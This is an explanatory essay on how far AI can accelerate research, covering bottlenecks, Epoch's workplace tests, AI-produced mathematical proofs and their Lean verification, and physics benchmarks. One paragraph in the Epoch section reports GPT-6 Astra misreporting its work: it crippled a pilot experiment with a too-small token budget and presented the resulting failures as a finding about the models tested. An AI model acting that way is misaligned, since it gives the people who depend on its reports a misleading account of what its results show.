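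Ways around these bottlenecks would themselves be slow to develop. Researchers must compare a new cell model with real animals before relying on it, and a large instrument takes years to build. The first improvements would therefore arrive at something like today's pace, and only later ones would benefit from them. But nobody has ever applied as much thought to avoiding delays as a superintelligence could, so today's delays are weak evidence of how short they could become.

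### The scarcity inversion

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory supposes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. Universities and laboratories now organise themselves around a shortage of expert time. If that shortage ended, hypotheses, software and analyses would be plentiful, and he expects four other things to be scarce: selection (deciding which questions deserve attention), physical access (getting an experiment or observation done), validation (working out which claims the evidence supports) and institutional choice (deciding whether to act on a result, and answering for the decision). He calls this change the "scarcity inversion".

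His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument has time to test only two. It would still have time for only two if the agents proposed a million compositions. Before anyone can declare success, somebody has to connect the measurements to calibration records and to how the sample was processed. The project leader may also have to choose between the candidate that would teach the most and the one that an urgent mission needs.

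DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He answers that some tasks depend on things reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

This answer works well for physical access but less well for selection. If AI chose experiments better than any committee, only instrument time would be scarce, which is a limit on physical access. Validation likewise involves both reasoning about evidence, which gets easier, and collecting more of it, which may not. DeBardeleben cites a benchmark on which automated ranking of hypotheses was far from reliable, but that result applies to the models of 2026, not the far more capable ones he assumes. Selection would still limit research where it depends on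 values, such as how much risk or delay to accept for the sake of knowledge.

Research would also be slowed where institutions choose to leave decisions to people. This limit differs from the others because people could remove it by letting AI systems decide. DeBardeleben argues against this because misusing authority has no consequences for present systems' own future, so they can't be accountable as people are. If he is right, people would have good reason to keep making these decisions themselves and accept the delay. A laboratory that did so might fall behind one that let AI systems decide.

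### How far judgement lags

DeBardeleben's premise is that AI can choose and check as well as people, which it could not yet do in late 2026. In the October round of a test based on its own work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output by the same criteria as an employee's work, so a score of 100 per cent would mean a model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

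In one failure of validation, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them. Running the same experiment a thousand times would only have repeated the mistake.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also found that Fable 5.2 was much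 worse than people at parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

These are a few tasks from one organisation, and Epoch removes a task once models can do it, so the remaining tasks are ones models still fail. It dropped basic chart-making in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month, so the lag in judgement may be short.

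In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. One round of rejections is good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing.

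Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. They contrast this view with two others. "Technological determinists" expect superintelligence to remove all bottlenecks, while defenders of the status quo treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and his colleagues cite Amodei's forecast as an example of determinism, which is unfair because his essay gives a lot of space to limiting factors. They and Amodei disagree mainly about how quickly people and institutions can change.

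### Why daily life had changed little

By autumn 2026, AI had changed everyday life and the growth statistics surprisingly little. In another essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith points out that AI was settling famous mathematical problems while people commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay much as before. There had been no great disruption to employment, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Hong and colleagues wrote in October that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark successes.

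Some writers blame friction. Smith quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who points to governance and similar obstacles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Hong and her colleagues suggest that the models aren't good enough yet. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that scores 65 per cent, so much of the saving comes only when a model reaches the full standard and can take over the task. This has happened with only one task, making basic charts, which Epoch now partly automates.

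A more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly spherical, it can't get much rounder. In a passage Smith quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real-world outcomes depend so much on chance that trained people already predict them about as well as possible. They expect that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than people do. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but does not produce new facts.

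Each of these explanations would lead us to expect something different. If the models are not good enough, their effects should appear task by task as they reach the standard each task requires. If friction is the cause, change should come first where few people have to give permission. Mathematics and software did change first, but their results are also easy to check, so this fits either of the first two explanations. If returns are diminishing, better models should bring little improvement on tasks of judgement, and the rise in Epoch's best score is mild evidence against that. In any case, we can learn little about the economic effect of superintelligence from models that still fall short of a competent employee.

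### Ways round the limits

Simulation mainly eases the shortage of physical access. In DeBardeleben's materials search, it rules out 9,960 of 10,000 candidates before anyone uses a furnace. But every simulation depends on models, parameters and validation data from the world, and its results can be trusted only where someone has compared it with measurements. More simulation therefore makes good measurements more valuable. Simulation also can't predict a chaotic system further ahead than the precision of the starting data allows.

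Better experimental design reduces the number of rounds of testing, so the speed of the outside world limits research less. Suppose one of a thousand compounds has some useful effect and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. If mixing them doesn't hide the effect, a researcher can test half of them together, keep whichever half contains the active one, and repeat until it is found. This takes about ten weeks, even though each test still takes a week. Amodei thinks there is still a minimum number of rounds, because experiments reveal things that nobody can deduce.

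Robotic laboratories can further reduce the number of rounds by running more tests in parallel. With enough robots, all thousand compounds could be tested in one week. Robots can also be combined with efficient experimental design. Testing 32 mixtures in the first week and the 32 members of the active mixture in the second would find the compound with 64 tests. Parallel work doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it doesn't make cells grow faster. DeBardeleben describes "closed-loop" laboratories, in which AI agents propose experiments, run the instruments, analyse the results and choose the next measurement. He expects them to be most useful where samples and procedures can be standardised, and least useful for unique observations, fieldwork and large facilities.

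Old data can reduce the need for new data and sometimes help with validation. Measurements from one research programme can test a claim from another if the records include the calibration and experimental conditions. DeBardeleben warns that a large archive with poor records may be less useful than a small one with clear origins. Smith hopes that AI will find regularities in large datasets that are too diffuse for a person to notice or put into words. He also thinks it could capture practical knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, no one at the German company Zeiss can fully explain how it makes such good glass, because the skill consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. Cameras and sensors in a factory like that could record these techniques as people work. None of this replaces a measurement that nobody has made, so better analysis alone may not settle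 the theories of particle physics.

These methods do little about the constraints people impose. Kapoor and colleagues treat such constraints as the starting point for further work, and ask what prevents drugs from being tested by simulation and how regulators could change their procedures. AI could draft new procedures in an afternoon, but legislators and regulators would still have to agree to them. Regulators would also want to see that simulated trials match real ones before relying on them, so the first drugs under the new system would probably need ordinary trials as well.

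## Mathematics, where the whole of research can run in a computer

Mathematics has almost none of these delays. Researchers can state a problem, search for an answer and verify it entirely on a computer, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or for an instrument to become available. DeBardeleben says this is why the change he describes is reaching mathematics and algorithm and software design first. Mathematics in 2026 is the closest thing to an observed case of the acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast for technology as a whole.

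The loop is easiest to see where a program can score each attempt. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites a program, an automatic evaluator tests the new version, and the score guides the next rewrite. The system produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in that setting for 56 years. Finding the new method took a long search, but anyone can check it with routine algebra.

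DeBardeleben's strongest data come from the degree–diameter problem, which is to build the largest possible network in which each point has at most d links and any two points are at most k steps apart. A public table lists the best known network for 126 combinations of d and k. Its log lists 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, far more records than in any earlier year, in 80 of the 126 entries. The older logs are incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the whole increase.

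Proofs are harder to score than networks because a proof with one false step can look nearly perfect. Lean provides a decisive check for proofs too, but many of the AI proofs of 2026 came without such a check.

### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

Until 2026, AI systems had mostly assisted with open problems. GPT-5 contributed to several posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by searching the literature and drafting proofs, with experts correcting its work. In May 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved one of Erdős's conjectures outright, 80 years after he made it, as De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than n, about as fast as a well-chosen square grid allows, but some arrangements make it grow faster.

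The next famous problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The question is whether the equations always simulate fluids in a way that makes sense or sometimes break down (Caltech, *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations*). In a breakdown, or "blowup", a flow that starts smooth develops infinite speeds or gradients after a finite time. On 8 September (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*), OpenAI announced a solution to the problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. As many as 10,000 agents had worked on it. They proved that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can blow up, and the institute's official wording of the problem allows such a force.

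Hours earlier Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released proofs of blowup for three related systems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They had used AI heavily, but the basic idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that the method starts with an existing flow and adds a small, localised, rapidly varying ripple. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Just before blowup the ripple becomes dominant, and the next, finer ripple is added to it. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if each is short enough. Earlier versions of the method needed a rough outside force, but the new one works with a perfectly smooth one.

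Both teams relied on Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying written argument works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof, as Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

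On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes how they did it for Navier–Stokes. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then proves that an exact solution exists near it. Specialists had expected a proof to use this method. A companion proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu, was already in a form people could read.

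### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 open problems. The company sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), though Quanta Magazine later gave the number as 377. If each group settles one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted.

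The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. At that rate, all 372 results would take about 1,100 hours, or 46 days for a single copy working without a break. If the failures took as long, all 4,000 attempts would take about 12,000 hours, or half a day for a thousand copies. Most of these problems don't depend on one another, so adding copies speeds up the work almost without limit. A laboratory would have to buy a thousand sets of equipment to run a thousand experiments at once.

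Some of the problems were more than a century old. None of the papers fully solved any of the five Millennium problems still open at the time, as 王 (2026) reports in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*. OpenAI followed the advice of a panel of mathematicians and published the papers before people had checked them, or even understood them all. Kevin Buzzard supported the decision because mathematicians would otherwise have kept trying to prove theorems that already had proofs.

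About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed. In some papers, the Lean code does not cover the main result. One of these claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but Xena points out that the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

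### A month of hardness results

The most surprising result of the autumn was about the limits of computation. The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm would need at least cⁿ steps, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

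On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by its AI. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. It came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a refutation of its own. Such an algorithm can still be slow. One that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem with 10,000 variables. The refutation therefore leaves open the larger question of P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

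A month later, AI proved that a different problem is hard. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. The permanent is calculated by changing every minus sign in the determinant's formula to a plus, which gives ad + bc here. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no circuit of polynomial size, using only addition, multiplication and constants, can calculate the permanent. His conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day.

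Anthropic's version proves that the circuit needs at least exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c. Since nᵏ equals exp(k ln n), this bound eventually overtakes every power of n, but slowly. If c were 1, it would pass n¹⁰ only once ln n exceeded 1,000, which means matrices with more than 10⁴³⁴ rows. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates, so the number actually needed could be far larger than the bound.

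On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, in which a planner maximises a quantity such as profit under constraints that are straight-line relations. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid in a high-dimensional space, and if a best plan exists, one usually lies at a corner. The first result is an algorithm that finds a best plan in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners. Because the classic simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner, the disproof means that no version of it can be fast from every starting point.

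### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a strict limit on how irregularly the primes occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, so the count of primes up to n can be estimated by treating each number x as prime with probability 1 ÷ ln x. In Aaronson's plain version, the Riemann hypothesis is that the real count stays within about √n of this estimate, apart from a small correction, as it would if the primes were random. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263, well under the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

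Riemann derived this from the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when the real part of the complex number s is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of s. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and if the zero has real part b, the wave's height grows roughly like nᵇ. If every b is 1/2, the error stays near √n.

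Before November, AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line, so b is never more than 7/8. When n is a trillion, n^(7/8) is about 32 billion, which is almost as large as the number of primes itself. For much larger n, that error also becomes negligible compared with the number of primes, and Aaronson thinks the earlier result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

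### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Anthropic had tried the problem in August. It reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new partial result about the zeros, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who checked it. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the timeline in Alpöge's four-page note on the full proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks.

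Alpöge traces the argument to a method by Sergei Stepanov. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting a double root twice. If every solution of some equation is a tenfold root of that polynomial, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used polynomials like this to count points on curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His count was tight enough to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in that setting.

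Nobody knew how to do this with the ordinary integers, where "vanishing ten times over" has no obvious meaning. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts between unitary groups. A theta lift carries a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another, and the length of the chain grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the sum over primes. The rest of the proof uses many tools from across number theory.

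*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account of guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

### The four checks

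Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean came in 175,187 files, without comments. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Eight days earlier Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The kernel cannot judge this. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published Mathlib's statement well before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had any part in choosing the wording.
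2. Does the code compile? Until Lean has processed the files they are only text, and with a proof this size that is itself a difficulty. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all of them obtained the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a term so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis and means something else. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and the two comparison tools then matched Alpöge's theorem to it.
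4. Does the proof depend on a fault in the checker? Several independent kernels accepted it, among them con-leche and a second checker with its own proof of correctness. They worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the work on his university's servers. He also listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's standard three. This check matters because an author could assume the hypothesis in an obscure file and then derive it. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the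 Riemann hypothesis.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had used AI models to look for problems and had reported finding some. The other proof, about 17 million lines long, went from release to certification in a day, while Conrad had not finished reading Masullo's draft after months. The difference is partly due to the proofs' sizes and to Masullo's draft being a year from its planned release.

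### A proof without a paper

Nobody could read the proof, because Alpöge published no written version. He wrote in his note that a prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long, a count he later corrected. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil and reconstruct the ideas.

The first steps went quickly. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others without proving them. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. They had made the code more than 200 times shorter in five days, and it passed all the same kinds of check. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of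 mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

Proofs that nobody has read affect any estimate of how much AI has accelerated mathematics, whatever they are worth as knowledge. As an invented example, suppose a theorem would have taken people ten years to prove and another two to understand. If AI proves it in six weeks and people still need two years to understand it, the whole process is less than six times faster, even though the proof came more than 80 times faster. If AI also cuts the time needed to understand it to two months, the whole process is about 40 times faster. The shorter proof is some evidence that AI can help people understand proofs, though shortening a program does not by itself explain it.

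### Expected and unexpected answers

Most of these results answered yes-or-no questions on which experts already had an opinion. They were right about some and badly wrong about others:

| Question | Answer | Usual expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the permanent hard to calculate (VP ≠ VNP)? | Yes | Yes |
| Can Navier–Stokes flows blow up? | Yes | Divided, with many specialists leaning to yes |
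| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | No | Yes |
| Is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true? | No | Yes |
| Is the Jacobian conjecture true? | No | Yes |

The evidence of what mathematicians expected for Navier–Stokes is informal. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, reports that its author, a mathematician, had heard many specialists say over the years that blowup was more likely. The Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions built from polynomials, held that if such a function scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it.

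Experts had much better evidence for some of these beliefs than for others. Computers had confirmed that the first ten trillion zeros of the zeta function lie on the line, and mathematicians had proved the analogue over finite fields. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, much of the evidence was that many clever people had looked for a counterexample and not found one.

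A failed search for a counterexample is stronger evidence for a conjecture if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a conjecture starts with an 80 per cent chance of being true. If people would have found any counterexample nine times out of ten, their failure raises the chance to about 98 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent if they would have found it one time in ten. These figures are invented, but AI has now found counterexamples that people had missed for decades, so the second case is closer to the truth than most experts had assumed. Forecasters should therefore put less trust in an unproved claim that something is impossible when the main reason to believe it is that nobody has done it.

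We should not conclude that half of what mathematicians believe is false. This sample includes only the problems that AI happened to solve, and AI may find disproofs easier because a single counterexample is enough. VP ≠ VNP also shows that mathematicians can be right when they have long believed a problem is hard.

Forecasters correctly expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but their predicted date was nine years too late. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

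### How much guidance people gave

The amount of human help varied widely and did not depend on how famous the problem was. Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes writes that most of the October results came from a single prompt, and contrasts this with Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work on Riemann. Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote in November that AI had generated the main ideas of their fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network, and that they had verified and simplified those ideas. The forced blowup results took much more human work. Alpöge and Buckmaster started from an approach that two people had developed over several years, and spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form.

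In nearly all these cases people chose the problem. OpenAI's model attempted 4,000 questions that mathematicians already thought worth asking, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for 167 years. The partial result of August is a small exception, because nobody had asked Claude for it. AI has shown that it can answer questions that were far too hard for people, but there is much less evidence that it can decide which questions are worth answering. This difference is hard to see in mathematics because the field has so many old questions still to answer.

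Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, whereas Buzzard's project had a five-year grant. The apparent 170-fold speed-up is also not an exact comparison, because the two were not doing quite the same job. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude followed an account of the proof from 1995, while Buzzard was formalising a more modern one.

### What has followed in practice

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has changed very little outside mathematics so far. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects no new technology to come directly from it. The effect inside mathematics is large, because hundreds of theorems assumed that the hypothesis was true, and many of these now hold unconditionally.

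The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis has little practical effect, as primality testing shows. In 1976 Gary Miller published a quick test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if the hypothesis was true. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the test is certain, but it must try about 950,000 values to check a 300-digit number. Software instead tries a few dozen values at random and accepts a tiny chance of error. Engineers were already acting as if the hypothesis were true, so the proof doesn't change what they do.

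Navier–Stokes is similar. Tao (2026) wrote a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because the practical strengths and limits of fluid simulation were already well understood. The new algorithm for linear programming is more likely to be useful in practice, but existing software already solves most real problems quickly, and an algorithm with a good guarantee on its running time can still be slow on ordinary cases. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mainly affected theory. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those conclusions are now unsupported.

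Four of the seven Millennium problems remained wholly or partly open in early December. One was P versus NP, which Aaronson calls "the Final Boss of the Math We've Cared About". In physics, nobody had proved that Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle it allows has a mass above zero. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture links the number of rational points on an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, to an associated L-function. The Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomials come from smaller shapes defined the same way. OpenAI has partial results on both conjectures. A proof of the Hodge conjecture would be harder to certify than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. The current attempt to state the conjecture in Lean needs over 10,000 lines of its own, and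 somebody would have to read them to answer the first of Buzzard's questions.

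## Physics and chemistry, where theory waits on measurement

Mathematicians can check an answer on a computer, but physicists and chemists have to compare theirs with measurements. How much this slows them depends on the problem. Some open problems are about what an accepted theory predicts, and unlimited reasoning would settle most of these. When physicists have to choose between theories, reasoning is enough only if existing data or logical consistency rule out all but one. Reasoning can also supply a recipe for a new substance or a design for a new device, but somebody still has to make it and test it.

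### Calculation within an accepted theory

In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model could not have memorised the answer. It got the answer wrong but did better than Raju expected (Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). He and his colleagues then collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, released in October as *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues 2026). A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. A program can check every answer, and nobody could guess them.

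One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black string, a stretched relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. The Page time is roughly when information starts to come out. The solver has to find a published paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without going wrong at points where they become singular. Raju, who co-wrote that paper, needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

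GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run its own programs. The whole set cost $116. Without web search it still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature. Each system attempted the set only once, so Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent. The problem it missed asks for the equation behind a given curve, and the intended solution departs slightly from the rules.

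Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems. The specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. Kagan-Kans puts its score before these corrections at nearly 90 per cent. If the corrections account for the whole rise, about one expert solution in ten was wrong. Raju does not plan a second edition. He says in 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that well-defined calculations people can do are near the limit of their usefulness as a test, and that the problems beyond them are open research.

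Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, because known techniques lead to the answer. A physicist usually reaches such a calculation late in a project, after somebody has built a theory, found a good question to ask about it and put that question in a form that can be calculated. In the researchers' experience, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and the new problems the agents propose focus on dull details. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions.

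A second benchmark does put numbers on the gap. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, had 42 physicists turn their own research into 56 tasks. An agent gets the sort of brief that a supervisor gives at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to produce both numerical results and a paper. The original projects took about 270 days on average. To pass, an agent must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the task's author considers essential to scientific validity. Five models took both tests:

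| Model | TheoPhysEval | FrontierPhysics, numbers right | FrontierPhysics, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 11% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 7% | 4% |

Physicists read all 168 of Astra's attempts in one configuration. Few failed because Astra lacked knowledge of physics. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48 per cent of the failures, and poor physical intuition to 34 per cent. A typical lapse was checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Nine attempts were wrongly marked as failures, but correcting this raises the pass rate in that configuration only to 20 per cent. A ten-hour limit may also hurt agents, although the physicists' diagnosis suggests that more time alone would not fix most of the failures.

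### New theoretical results

AI systems have also found things that no physicist knew. In February 2026, OpenAI and four academic physicists published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called an amplitude. They have a standard argument that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has minus helicity.

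The argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, as Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. They give the amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the formula has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in one special region, where the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0 apart from standard factors. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists checked it by hand.

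The result is correct but narrower than its title suggests. The special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider could produce it. According to *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), physicists had already conjectured that the amplitude is nonzero in such special cases, and it is still zero in general.

Later results were harder to obtain. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that people knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Claude took about a month to do it. The calculation was in N=4 super-Yang–Mills, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, and each "loop" is a further, much more laborious correction to an amplitude. Skuse (2026)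 reports in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* that Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi used Claude to explain a mathematical relation they had noticed ten years earlier in the physics of jamming, in which loose grains lock into a rigid pile.

By December OpenAI had also announced a solution to the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to show that the theory makes mathematical sense. By then Anthropic had announced that Claude had solved an open problem about black holes. Critics called the importance of the Yang–Mills result exaggerated, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Physicists had relied on Yang–Mills theory for half a century without such a proof, so the result gives them no new prediction to test.

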